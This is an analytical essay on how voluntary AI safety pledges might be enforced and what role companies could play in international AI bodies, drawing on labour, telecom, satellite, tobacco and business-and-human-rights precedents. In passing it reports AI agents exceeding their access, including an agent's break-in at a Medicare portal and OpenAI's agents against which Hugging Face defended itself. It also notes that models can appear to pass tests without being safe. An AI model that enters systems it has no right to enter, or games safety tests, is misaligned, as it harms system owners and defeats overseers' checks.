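Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company misleads consumers if it tells them that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not just aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers decide to buy. If OpenAI advertised its signature of the Paris Call to French customers and turned out to have no way of shutting down its agents, a French regulator would have a plausible case, provided a court accepted that the Paris Call was a code of conduct. The regulator would have almost no case over the promise to support evaluations where appropriate.

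Investors and securities regulators can sue too. In 2019 a dam belonging to the Brazilian mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho and killed 270 people. The SEC accused Vale of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports, and in 2023 Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. The case rested on the specific allegation that Vale had obtained false safety certificates while telling the public that its dams were stable. General statements are much harder to challenge. In 2019 an American appeals court dismissed a claim against the insurer Cigna because its statements about integrity and compliance were too generic for investors to rely on. A company that wrote "we believe each company should" have controls would have a similar defence, but one that falsely told investors an outside auditor had approved its controls would not. American fraud rules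 also cover private sales of shares, so a developer does not have to be listed to face such a claim.

When a company makes a promise in a contract, the other party can enforce it. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. Unlike most corporate codes, the Accord was legally binding, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if the brand failed to pay for repairs at its suppliers' factories. They brought two cases in The Hague, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million. More than 200 companies eventually signed the Accord.

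A developer could sign a contract like the Bangladesh agreement with a public safety institute, an option AI negotiators have hardly used. The developer would promise to give the institute access to new models and to report incidents within a fixed number of days. If they agreed to arbitration, courts in more than 170 countries would generally have to enforce an award under the New York Convention of 1958. That would avoid the difficulty European regulators had collecting fines from Clearview. The brands signed in 2013 because the disaster had shamed them and consumers were threatening boycotts, so a developer might need similar pressure to sign.

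Contracts with a government agency can also carry penalties. One example is the CFIUS agreements that the accord's critic used to negotiate. The law allows CFIUS to fine a company that breaks one, and in 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for doing so.

Governments can also use their purchasing power to hold companies to their safety pledges. If a public contract requires the supplier to follow its own safety framework, a false claim for payment can bring triple damages under the US False Claims Act, and a whistleblower who exposes it can receive a share of the money. In 2025 Raytheon and a related company paid $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met cybersecurity requirements in their defence contracts. This approach works only on companies that want government business, and governments can also use it to loosen a company's restrictions. The Pentagon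 used its purchasing power to press Anthropic to remove limits on how the military could use its models.

Finally, legislators can copy a pledge into law. California did something close to this in September 2025, when it required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the thresholds they use, and to follow it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Seoul commitments had called for much the same document, which was easier to require from companies that had already written one. Signatories of the White House accord accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

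A law that resembles a pledge may not have resulted from it. Since 2022 the EU has required websites to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order, but the European Commission had proposed that rule six months before the Christchurch attack.

The promises governments make in a pledge could in theory bind them without any legislation. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself by publicly announcing that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the court based this on France's evident intention to be bound, and governments that sign a political declaration usually intend not to be. The whistleblower promise in the Paris Call is specific enough that citizens could reasonably ask about it in parliament, but they could not enforce it in court.

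### Whether pledges are worth having

CeSIA, a French group that campaigns on AI safety, thought the Paris Call lacked enforcement. Even before the meeting, its newsletter article *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* had argued that companies and governments would abandon, evade or ignore voluntary principles, and that AI needed common red lines with international checks. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the content, but that the call would fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before". Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* pointed out that the Paris Call has no penalties or compulsory deadlines, and that no authority can order a shutdown under it. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how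 effective it could be without the two countries that lead the field.

The French presidency defends the Paris Call as the first declaration to gather AI companies' commitments to an international response. Companies from several continents had made commitments in Seoul two years earlier, but governments promised nothing in the same document, so the claim is fair if it means a joint text. No company has signed an AI treaty. Pledges are also quick to conclude. The Christchurch Call took two months and the Paris Call less than five from the Évian talks, while the Council of Europe's AI convention is still not in force more than two years after it opened for signature.

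Some past pledges have had results. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and several of them had none before. The forum behind the Christchurch Call built a crisis protocol that its members use. Pledges seem to work best when companies already want the result or lose little by it, and when outsiders can quickly see whether the companies have delivered. A platform loses almost no revenue by removing a massacre video, but a developer that delays a model could lose its lead, and the decision depends on tests that only the developer can see.

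Selective signing is the more serious weakness. Mistral AI signed the Paris Call after missing the Seoul deadline, apparently without consequence, and Google and Meta suffered no obvious penalty for staying out of it. A pledge cannot protect the companies that sign from a competitor that refuses, which matters more as the promise becomes more burdensome. It can still record what willing companies will do, which is useful evidence for a regulator or legislature that later wants to require the same of everyone.

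Better drafting would help with some of the other weaknesses without a treaty. If the Paris Call's signatories replaced "timely information" with a 72-hour deadline and named the office in each country that should receive the report, anyone could check whether a developer had complied. A consumer regulator would have a firm commitment to enforce, and a parliament could copy the clause into law almost unchanged.

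## Companies inside international organizations

A company that signs a pledge gets no say in any organisation that might later enforce it. Some treaties have given companies seats, votes or shares in an international organisation, while the tobacco treaty requires governments to keep the tobacco industry out.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | Who votes | Who pays | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
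| International Labour Organization | Governments, employers and workers | Each delegate individually | Governments | States that ratify a convention |
| International Telecommunication Union | Governments, and companies in technical groups | Governments on treaties; companies have a say on some technical standards | Governments and member companies | States that accept its treaties |
| Intelsat, 1973 to 2001 | Governments and the companies they chose | Governments equally in one body, investors by share on the board | Investors, in proportion to use | States by treaty, companies by a separate agreement |
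| Tobacco convention | Governments, with health groups as observers | Governments | Governments | States, which must protect their policies from the industry |

### Employers' votes on labour treaties

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, has adopted treaties on working conditions since 1919. Each of its 187 member states may send four voting delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Every delegate votes individually, so the French workers' delegate can vote against the French government. Governments nominate all four, but they must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the country's most representative business and labour organisations. If a country sends only one of those two delegates, that person may speak but not vote.

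A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate voted, employers would have a quarter of the votes. They could not block a convention alone, but could with the support of just over one in six government delegates.

An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it, not the employers who vote for it. Every member government must submit a new convention to its legislature or other competent authority, normally within a year, even if it voted against the text. Employers' and workers' organisations can complain to the ILO that a state is not observing a convention it has ratified, so enforcement does not depend entirely on other governments, which often prefer not to accuse each other.

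Employers have sometimes used their position to obstruct the ILO. In 2012 they refused to agree on a list of countries whose breaches the conference should examine, because they disputed the ILO experts' view that its conventions protect a right to strike, so the conference examined no individual country that year. A convention can also pass without most employers' support but have little effect. Most employers abstained on the 1996 convention on home working, which passed, but fewer than 20 countries have ratified it.

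The two-one-one delegation would be hard to copy for AI. Most countries have no frontier developer to send, and the few developers that exist are too small a group to speak for the many more businesses that use AI. It is also unclear who would take the workers' place. Workers have trade unions, with members, elected leaders and a direct interest in opposing employers on many questions, but the people a dangerous model might harm have no such organisation. Consumer groups, independent scientists or unions could share the seat, but somebody would have to decide which of them were representative.

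A delegate from a state-owned developer, such as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, would probably give its government a third vote. The United States left the ILO in 1977 partly over a similar complaint, that employers' and workers' delegates from communist countries were not independent of their governments. It returned in 1980.

### Paying members without a treaty vote

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency in Geneva, coordinates the use of radio frequencies and writes technical standards for networks. It has 194 member states, and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations also take part in its technical work, many as "sector members". A large company generally pays at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for membership of the standards sector, and it needs its own government's approval to join.

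Companies that join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as sector members can propose standards, send engineers to the groups that draft them and comment on the results. Under a fast procedure for technical texts, a standard takes effect without a vote if nobody raises a substantial objection within four weeks. The standards are voluntary unless a government or a contract requires them. Only states can vote on the ITU's treaties, such as the regulations that allocate radio frequencies.

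Companies nevertheless influence the treaties through their governments. In 2012 the American delegation to an ITU conference on telecommunications rules included staff from Google and other companies, and Google campaigned publicly against the proposed treaty. The United States refused to sign it, though 89 other states did. Companies can also gain a lot from non-binding standards. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that African countries often adopt ITU standards as policy.

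This arrangement would be the easiest to extend to AI, since it needs no new voting rights. Developers could help write the methods for testing models, while governments decided which results were good enough for release. But the choice of method can determine much of the outcome. If developers chose tests that were easy for their own models, governments might set thresholds without realising how little the scores meant.

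### Comsat and the Intelsat agreements

Intelsat began in 1964 as a joint venture to build and run a global network of communications satellites. The United States wanted other countries to take part, but it had already given the American share of the business to Comsat, a private corporation. Most other countries ran their telephone systems through state monopolies. Governments therefore signed a treaty, and each government either signed a second agreement itself or designated a telecommunications company or agency to sign it. The permanent version of this arrangement took effect in February 1973.

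Comsat was a party to the second document, the Operating Agreement, so it had its own duties to contribute capital, pay for the satellite capacity it used and submit disputes to arbitration. An investor more than three months late with a capital contribution automatically lost its rights in the organisation until it paid. American law governed relations between Comsat and the US government, which instructed the company on how to vote on matters affecting national policy.

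Each investor's share depended on its use of the satellites. Governments had one vote each in an assembly that considered general policy, but members of the board that ran the business had votes in proportion to their shares. Comsat held 61 per cent at the start and also managed the system, which other members resented. The permanent agreements capped each board member at 40 per cent of the votes. An important decision needed the support of at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three members, regardless of their shares, so the three largest investors could not block a proposal that everyone else supported.

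Intelsat worked well technically, but its members had an interest in keeping rivals out. The treaty required them to consult the organisation before setting up a competing international system, and many of the investors were monopolies that controlled access to their home markets. In 1984 President Reagan decided that separate American systems were in the national interest, and PanAmSat, a private competitor, began service in 1988. PanAmSat sued Comsat under American competition law, and in 1991 an appeals court held that Comsat was immune for its actions as the American participant in Intelsat, but not for its ordinary business as a telephone carrier.

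Pressure from competitors continued, and in 2000 Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's access to the American market if it did not privatise. In July 2001 the organisation transferred its satellites to a new company, Intelsat Ltd, and the former investors received shares in it. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer countries. Intelsat later went through bankruptcy, and the Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it in 2025.

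Intelsat is the only one of the four arrangements that put obligations directly on private companies. It could do so because investors needed what the organisation owned. Once PanAmSat and undersea fibre cables offered alternatives, membership became less valuable and there was less reason for a special arrangement.

### Why the tobacco industry has no seat

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, in force since 2005, has 183 parties. Under Article 5.3, they must protect their public health policies on tobacco from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The guidelines they adopted for the article in 2008 describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health.

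The guidelines, which are not binding in themselves, advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it and to hold those meetings in public where possible. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, keep its employees out of their delegations to treaty meetings, and treat state-owned tobacco companies like any other. The companies must still obey the laws that result.

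Lawsuits by American states in the 1990s forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 2000 a committee of experts under Thomas Zeltner, a Swiss health official, relied largely on these documents to report on the companies' campaign against the World Health Organization. The companies had tried to cut the organisation's tobacco budget, turn other UN agencies against it and persuade developing countries that smoking was a rich country's concern. They had worked through groups that appeared independent and through paid consultants who held positions at the organisation. Philip Morris had also planned to spend millions of dollars to counter a study of second-hand smoke by the organisation's cancer research agency.

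Article 5.3 is hard to apply where the state owns the industry. China's tobacco monopoly is both a government agency and the country's dominant cigarette company, and its officials have joined Chinese delegations to the treaty's meetings.

A complete ban on AI developers would be hard to justify on the same grounds. Tobacco companies sell a product that kills many of the people who use it as intended, so better health policy generally means lower sales. AI developers, by contrast, lose customers and reputation when their models behave dangerously. They still have reasons to weaken rules, and they have done so. In 2023 Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act while its chief executive was calling for regulation. This was ordinary lobbying, not a secret campaign like the one Zeltner described. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's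 AI Strategy* (2026), the FTC has since opened an investigation that should compel AI companies to hand over documents and their executives to testify. The investigation may show whether the companies' private and public positions match.

Several of the tobacco guidelines would still make sense for AI. Governments could disclose their meetings with developers, refuse to let developers' employees join their delegations, and apply the same rules to state-owned laboratories.

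### The September call and the Security Council

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), launched in September, proposes an organisation in which companies would have no obvious role. Its 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission.

The signatories ask companies to include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in their safety protocols and to give outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Only a government can make the tests mandatory, since a company can only promise to test its own models, but the text does not specify who would require them. The leaders want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The proposed institution would also be able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

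Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors enter private nuclear plants under agreements with governments, and the plants' owners have no vote in the agency. An AI agency on that model would treat developers mainly as companies to inspect. The call creates nothing by itself. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that governments would still have to negotiate the thresholds and any testing rules, and that Britain had not signed.

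Two days later, on 23 September, France convened a meeting of the UN Security Council at which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke. The Council can invite anyone to give it information, but guests have no vote and take on no duties. *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, in The Times of Israel, reports Altman as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

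Amodei suggested that governments begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, as Zee News' *Too powerful, too intimidating* reported. He also wanted common standards for testing models, a way for states to verify one another's commitments and a system for notifying countries of serious incidents.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that governments should not accept the claim that developers "are trapped in a race", because the companies had chosen to race. That criticism does not fit Altman's speech very well, since he told the same meeting that companies could slow down and had done so before.

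The executives' advice also reflected their businesses. Delangue, whose company hosts open models, said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He argued that the world needed open-source AI "more than ever", according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). This was useful evidence that governments might not have heard otherwise, but Delangue had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

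The General Assembly resolution that created the UN scientific panel in August 2025 requires its members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose relevant financial, professional and personal interests. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot be members, but employees of AI companies can. The panel summarises evidence and does not make rules, so a conflicted member poses less risk than one on a body that set thresholds. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel.

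### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Meanwhile, developers are planning a body of their own. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led organisation that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and which Constantin (2026) describes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*.

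Altman and Amodei also published plans at about the same time. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models, and a single body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about the government's role, as Constantin (2026) explained in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the aviation regulator, that could block a release.

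OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to set up the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

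Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. 李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, attributed their move toward an AI safety organization partly to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, after which a draft executive order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to find agreement within the industry first.

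According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. It would also define how laboratories should carry out their voluntary promises. The working group has not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Some members think it should, because they doubt that the US government's testing centre has enough resources.

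The new authority does not appear to have launched by early December 2026. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the six companies that signed its September accord would hire an outside auditor by the end of December and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to publish a timetable for technical controls to keep models out of other people's systems. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reported the statement. It is not clear whether the new authority would write any of these standards.

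The comparison with FINRA is partly misleading because, although FINRA is a private organisation, federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join it. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, and the SEC approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had set out what enforcement powers the AI authority would have. Unless a law required membership, a developer that disliked the authority's findings could leave.

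### Whether developers should have seats

Developers know things that governments do not, such as how a model can appear to pass a test without being safe. An organisation that ignored them might write requirements that no laboratory could carry out. Developers also hold most of the evidence, as OpenAI did about the Medicare breach. An organisation that included them could ask them directly about near misses, although a law requiring them to report would be more reliable.

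Companies may also be more willing to follow rules they helped to write, though consulting them may be enough. The chemical industry advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and backed the treaty without having had a vote.

The main objection to including companies in international organizations is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. This can happen without bribery. If only a few hundred people can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them work for developers or hope to, officials will tend to share the companies' assumptions about which risks are realistic. Disclosure rules reveal these connections but leave officials just as dependent on the people who have them. A public testing institute that could afford to hire its own experts would do more to reduce that dependence.

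Seats can also protect established companies from new competitors. Amodei has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that laboratories can coordinate on safety. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging". The appeals court's decision on Comsat gives his concern some support, because Comsat's official status protected it from a competitor's lawsuit. In the planned authority, the three founders would help decide which models count as "frontier". 李 reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and that some in the industry feared the rules would make it harder for such developers to compete. If the standards required developers to be able to switch off every copy of their models, no open-weight developer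 could meet them.

The strongest safeguard would be to let developers speak and propose standards, as ITU sector members do, but reserve decisions on thresholds and stop orders for governments. Smaller developers should also get seats, and the organisation could pay for independent researchers to attend, who, unlike Google, cannot afford to send staff to every meeting.

### An Intelsat-type agreement for AI

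Developers could have duties of their own under an arrangement like Intelsat's. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed Intelsat in 2025 as a model for a joint international project to build advanced AI, but the same structure could serve an organisation that only tests models. Governments would conclude a treaty, and each would designate the frontier developers in its territory to sign an operating agreement. A developer that signed could agree to:

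- register any training run above a fixed size before it starts;
- give the organisation's evaluators access to a model before using it internally;
- report a serious incident within 72 hours;
- pay a share of the organisation's costs in proportion to the computing power it used that year;
- obey an order to stop a model at once, and challenge the order in arbitration afterwards.

The organisation could then act against OpenAI for a late report without first complaining to the US government. Arbitrators could award money or order OpenAI to grant access, much as the International Seabed Authority can enforce its contracts with miners.

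Intelsat's voting rules would need the most changes. It gave more votes to members that used more satellite capacity, which was reasonable for deciding how many satellites to build. But votes in proportion to computing power would give the most say to the companies with the most to lose from a stop order. Developers could vote by share on the budget, while a separate committee of governments decided safety questions. Intelsat's rule that all but three members could approve a decision would not work either, because on a board of six developers it would let half of them decide.

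A developer would also need a reason to sign. Intelsat offered satellites that a telephone company could not easily build alone, while OpenAI and Google already have data centres. Member governments could all agree to accept the organisation's test results, or they could allow only signatories to sell frontier models in their markets. The second incentive is much stronger, but it makes the agreement less voluntary and would give signatories an advantage over any competitor that had trouble joining. The treaty would therefore have to require the organisation to admit every developer that met published conditions.

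Withdrawal would be the hardest part of Intelsat to copy. When a company left, its government had to designate another company, take over the role itself or withdraw from the treaty. The satellites stayed with the organisation, but an AI developer that withdrew would keep its models. The operating agreement would therefore have to keep the developer's duties on testing, security and incident reports in force for every model it trained as a member.

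## The attempt to put treaty duties directly on corporations

Comsat had duties to Intelsat because it signed an agreement, and seabed miners accept theirs by contract, but neither method works on a company that refuses to sign. States could try to bind such a company by writing a treaty that imposes duties on it directly, without national law to implement them. Lawyers have argued about this for almost a century, and governments have discussed it at the UN for more than two decades, but states have seldom done it.

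### From rights to duties

Supporters of direct duties often start with a dispute about railway officials. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles made Danzig a free city and gave Poland control of its railways. In 1921 Poland and Danzig agreed on terms for the officials who moved into Polish service. Some officials wanted to sue the Polish railway administration for money under those terms, but the League of Nations' high commissioner decided that they could not base a claim on the agreement itself. Danzig appealed, and the League asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion.

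In the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Jurisdiction of the Courts of Danzig* (1928), Poland argued that the 1921 agreement created rights and obligations only between the two governments, that Polish legislation had never incorporated it, and that Poland answered only to Danzig for any breach. The judges accepted that a treaty does not, as such, create direct rights or obligations for individuals, but held that the parties could intend to adopt "definite rules creating individual rights and obligations and enforceable by the national courts". They found that intention in the agreement's wording, so the officials could sue on it in Danzig.

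The court mentioned obligations as well as rights, and the agreement itself subjected the officials to Polish disciplinary law. If the parties' intention decides the question, states should be able to impose duties on a company in the same way. International criminal law strengthens the argument. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal rejected the defence that international law binds only states, and convicted individuals of crimes under it. Andrew Clapham, a law professor in Geneva, has long argued that companies can have human rights duties too, within the limits of what they can do.

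Other lawyers reject the step from rights to duties. The Danzig officials were asking for money, so the court did not have to decide whether a treaty could burden somebody who objected. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets the parties presume that an outside state accepts a right (Article 36), but requires that state to accept an obligation expressly and in writing (Article 35). The comparison between outside states and companies is weak, though, because a government does not need a company's consent to license or fine it. If a government can impose a duty by statute, it is hard to see why it could not agree with other states to impose the same duty by treaty.

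The objection about content is stronger. Governments wrote human rights treaties for themselves, and a company cannot run fair trials or a public health service. John Knox, an American law professor, argued in 2008 that human rights law generally leaves governments to specify and enforce private duties. José Alvarez, another American scholar, has warned that companies treated as subjects of international law might use that status to claim more rights. These concerns would not rule out a treaty on AI, since negotiators could write its testing and reporting rules for developers from the start.

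The Danzig officials also had a court willing to hear them. States can declare in a treaty that a company has a duty, but this changes little if no court or agency can act on it.

### The Norms and the Guiding Principles

In August 2003 the UN's Sub-Commission on the Promotion and Protection of Human Rights, a body of 26 independent experts, approved a set of Norms for companies. Under the Norms, companies had to respect, protect and promote human rights within their "spheres of activity and influence". The experts also wanted the UN to monitor companies, and they wanted companies to compensate their victims.

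The International Chamber of Commerce and the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) campaigned against the Norms, and many governments disliked them too. In April 2004 the Commission on Human Rights, the body of governments to which the experts reported, said that it had not asked for the text and that it had no legal standing. The Commission also told the experts not to do any monitoring.

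The following year the UN appointed John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, to clarify what it should expect of companies. He thought the Norms overstated existing law by presenting these duties as ones companies already had. He also thought they failed to separate a company's role from a government's. Under the Norms, an oil company operating where the state neglected its schools might have become responsible for education.

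Ruggie's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and give companies a "responsibility" to respect human rights. Ruggie chose that word because the responsibility rests on what society expects and is not itself a legal duty. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011 without a vote. Some governments have since turned parts of them into law. Germany, for instance, passed a supply chain act in 2021, and the EU adopted a directive in 2024.

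### The mandate of 2014

Ecuador and South Africa wanted a treaty. Ecuador had a particular grievance against Texaco, which had drilled for oil in the Ecuadorian Amazon until the early 1990s and left pollution behind. Ecuador's courts eventually ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco, to pay $9.5 billion. Chevron has never paid. It had no significant assets in the country, and in 2014 an American judge found that the claimants' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud. South Africa was mainly concerned about the record of foreign mining companies, which many developing countries accuse of taking the profits and leaving damage behind.

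On 26 June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group to draft a binding treaty regulating multinationals and other businesses under human rights law. The vote was 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions. China voted in favour. The United States and the EU countries on the Council voted against, and the United States said it would not take part. The mandate did not specify whether the treaty should regulate companies directly or require governments to regulate them.

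### How the drafts dropped corporate duties

Ecuador, which has chaired the working group (the OEIGWG) throughout, initially proposed a treaty that would bind companies as well as states. The OEIGWG's *Elements for the Draft Legally Binding Instrument on Transnational Corporations* (2017) list companies among the actors the treaty would cover. Under this text, companies "shall" respect human rights wherever they operate and throughout their supply chains, prevent harm, and provide redress when a court or similar process has ordered it. They must also not undermine the rule of law.

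The sections on prevention and liability were more conventional. They required each state to hold companies liable under its own law and to make them draw up plans for preventing abuses. A mining company that used forced labour would therefore have broken the treaty, but its victims would ordinarily have had to sue under national law. The chair also raised the possibility of an international court for transnational corporations.

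Four business organisations rejected the proposal within a month. In the International Chamber of Commerce's *UN treaty on business and human rights* (2017), they called it "a big step backwards" that endangered the consensus behind the Guiding Principles. The EU also wanted the treaty to build on those principles, and insisted that it cover domestic companies as well as multinationals.

The first full draft, in July 2018, put the operative duties on states and mentioned companies' own duty to respect human rights only in the preamble. Revised drafts followed in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023 (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *UN binding treaty*). The 2019 draft extended the treaty to all businesses, as the EU had asked. The preamble of the OEIGWG's *Updated draft legally binding instrument* (2023) places the "primary obligation" on the state, which must protect people against abuses by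 businesses. The operative articles would require each state to make companies look for and prevent abuses, hold them liable for harm, and open its courts to victims.

The change was probably made in good part because most large multinationals have their headquarters in countries that had voted against the mandate or otherwise withheld support, and a treaty without those countries would hardly affect their companies. Duties on states also resembled the existing human rights treaties, which made them easier for sceptical governments to discuss. And because the 2017 proposal had relied on national law for most of its enforcement, removing the direct duties harmed victims less than it might seem.

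Many campaigners saw it as a retreat. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a network of more than 250 social movements, trade unions and other groups expressed "profound concerns" about the 2023 draft. Business groups still watch for any return of direct duties. The Centre reported that in October 2025 the United States Council for International Business (USCIB) and the IOE opposed new wording for Article 4.2, arguing that it placed state duties on companies. Miljö & Utveckling's *Stiltje i FN-processen om globalt företagsansvar* reports that USCIB also complained that the talks lacked transparency, and that the IOE wanted them to start again.

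### The session of October 2026

The working group met in Geneva for the twelfth time from 12 to 16 October 2026 and agreed on little more than a timetable. taz's *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft* reported that the next draft is due in February. Until then the 2023 draft remains the basic text, along with the chair's suggested new wording for some articles. The Global Policy Forum's *From the Limbu v Dyson case to global rule-making* (2026) expects a thirteenth round in autumn 2027.

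Governments still disagree about which companies the treaty should cover. China, South Africa, Cuba, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states want it to cover only transnational companies. According to taz, some of these governments fear that multinationals would otherwise shift the blame to local suppliers, while China and the Gulf states want to shield their state-owned companies. The EU, Britain, Brazil and others want to include every business, partly to avoid distorting competition. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by covering any company whose training runs exceed a set size, since a purely domestic company can train a dangerous model.

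Another dispute, over where victims can sue a company, would affect AI more. Some states want to allow suits where the company has its headquarters, and others only where the harm occurred. Governments also disagree about whether the treaty should prevail over investment agreements, and Qatar and Saudi Arabia oppose any explicit mention of environmental damage.

The United States joined some of the later talks but has now left them completely. The EU's position is ambiguous. Celia Sudhoff, who followed the session for the Global Policy Forum, told taz that the EU attends and makes statements but does not formally negotiate. A Commission spokesman replied that it takes part constructively. Interest elsewhere is fairly broad. CIDSE's *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) counts 63 states at the 2025 session. But the home governments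 of most frontier AI developers are either absent or trying to narrow the text.

### Corporate crime before an African court

African governments have gone further on paper. In June 2014 the African Union adopted the Malabo Protocol, which would add a criminal chamber to a planned African court. The court could try companies, because Article 46C covers "legal persons, with the exception of States". The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court covers only human beings, because negotiators in 1998 dropped a French proposal to include companies.

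The Malabo Protocol also addresses how to prove what a company intended or knew, which is difficult for any corporate offence. Prosecutors could prove intent by showing that the act was company policy, and knowledge by showing that the company as a whole had the relevant information, even if it was divided among several employees. The knowledge rule would be well suited to cases against AI developers, because one team may see an agent's logs while another knows which systems the agent had no right to enter.

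The court's 14 crimes include genocide, corruption, dumping hazardous waste and illegally exploiting natural resources. They do not include computer intrusion as such, so an agent's break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would fall outside them.

The protocol is not in force. Angola ratified it on 30 January 2024 and deposited its ratification that May, according to The Republic's *Angola Wants a Pan-African Court of Justice*. Human Rights Watch's *Angola Becomes First Country to Join African Criminal Court* (2024) noted that 14 more countries must ratify it. Schettini's *Is It Time to Reconsider the Creation of an African Criminal Court?* (2026) considers whether Angola's example will persuade others, and lists among the protocol's limitations a contested clause that protects serving heads of state and senior officials from trial.

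An international tribunal has punished a company at least once. In 2016 the UN-backed Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted the newspaper company Akhbar Beirut of contempt for publishing details of alleged witnesses, and fined it €6,000. The judges had to infer their power over companies, which the tribunal's founding texts did not mention.

### Investors' duties

Investment treaties mostly protect foreign companies, but a few also impose duties on them. Under the treaty that Morocco and Nigeria signed in December 2016, investors must assess the environmental and social impact of their projects and "uphold human rights" in the host state. Article 20 also exposes them to civil claims in their home country's courts if their decisions cause serious damage, injury or death in the host country. The treaty does not appear to have entered into force.

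The arrangement gives a company a reason to comply that the UN drafts do not. An investor needs the treaty to bring a claim against the host government, and arbitrators could take the investor's own breaches into account. But the investor usually decides whether arbitration happens.

*Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016) tested whether a company could owe duties under a treaty that did not state them explicitly. Urbaser, a Spanish company, held shares in a business with a concession to supply water and sewerage in part of Greater Buenos Aires. After the concession collapsed, Urbaser brought a claim against Argentina under a treaty between Spain and Argentina. Argentina counterclaimed for about $190 million, arguing that the investors had violated the human right to water by investing too little.

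The arbitrators accepted that they could hear the counterclaim and rejected the idea that companies can never have duties under international law. They thought a duty not to destroy other people's rights might bind a private party directly. But Argentina lost the counterclaim because the duty to supply water belonged to the state, and the investors had taken on theirs only through the concession contract.

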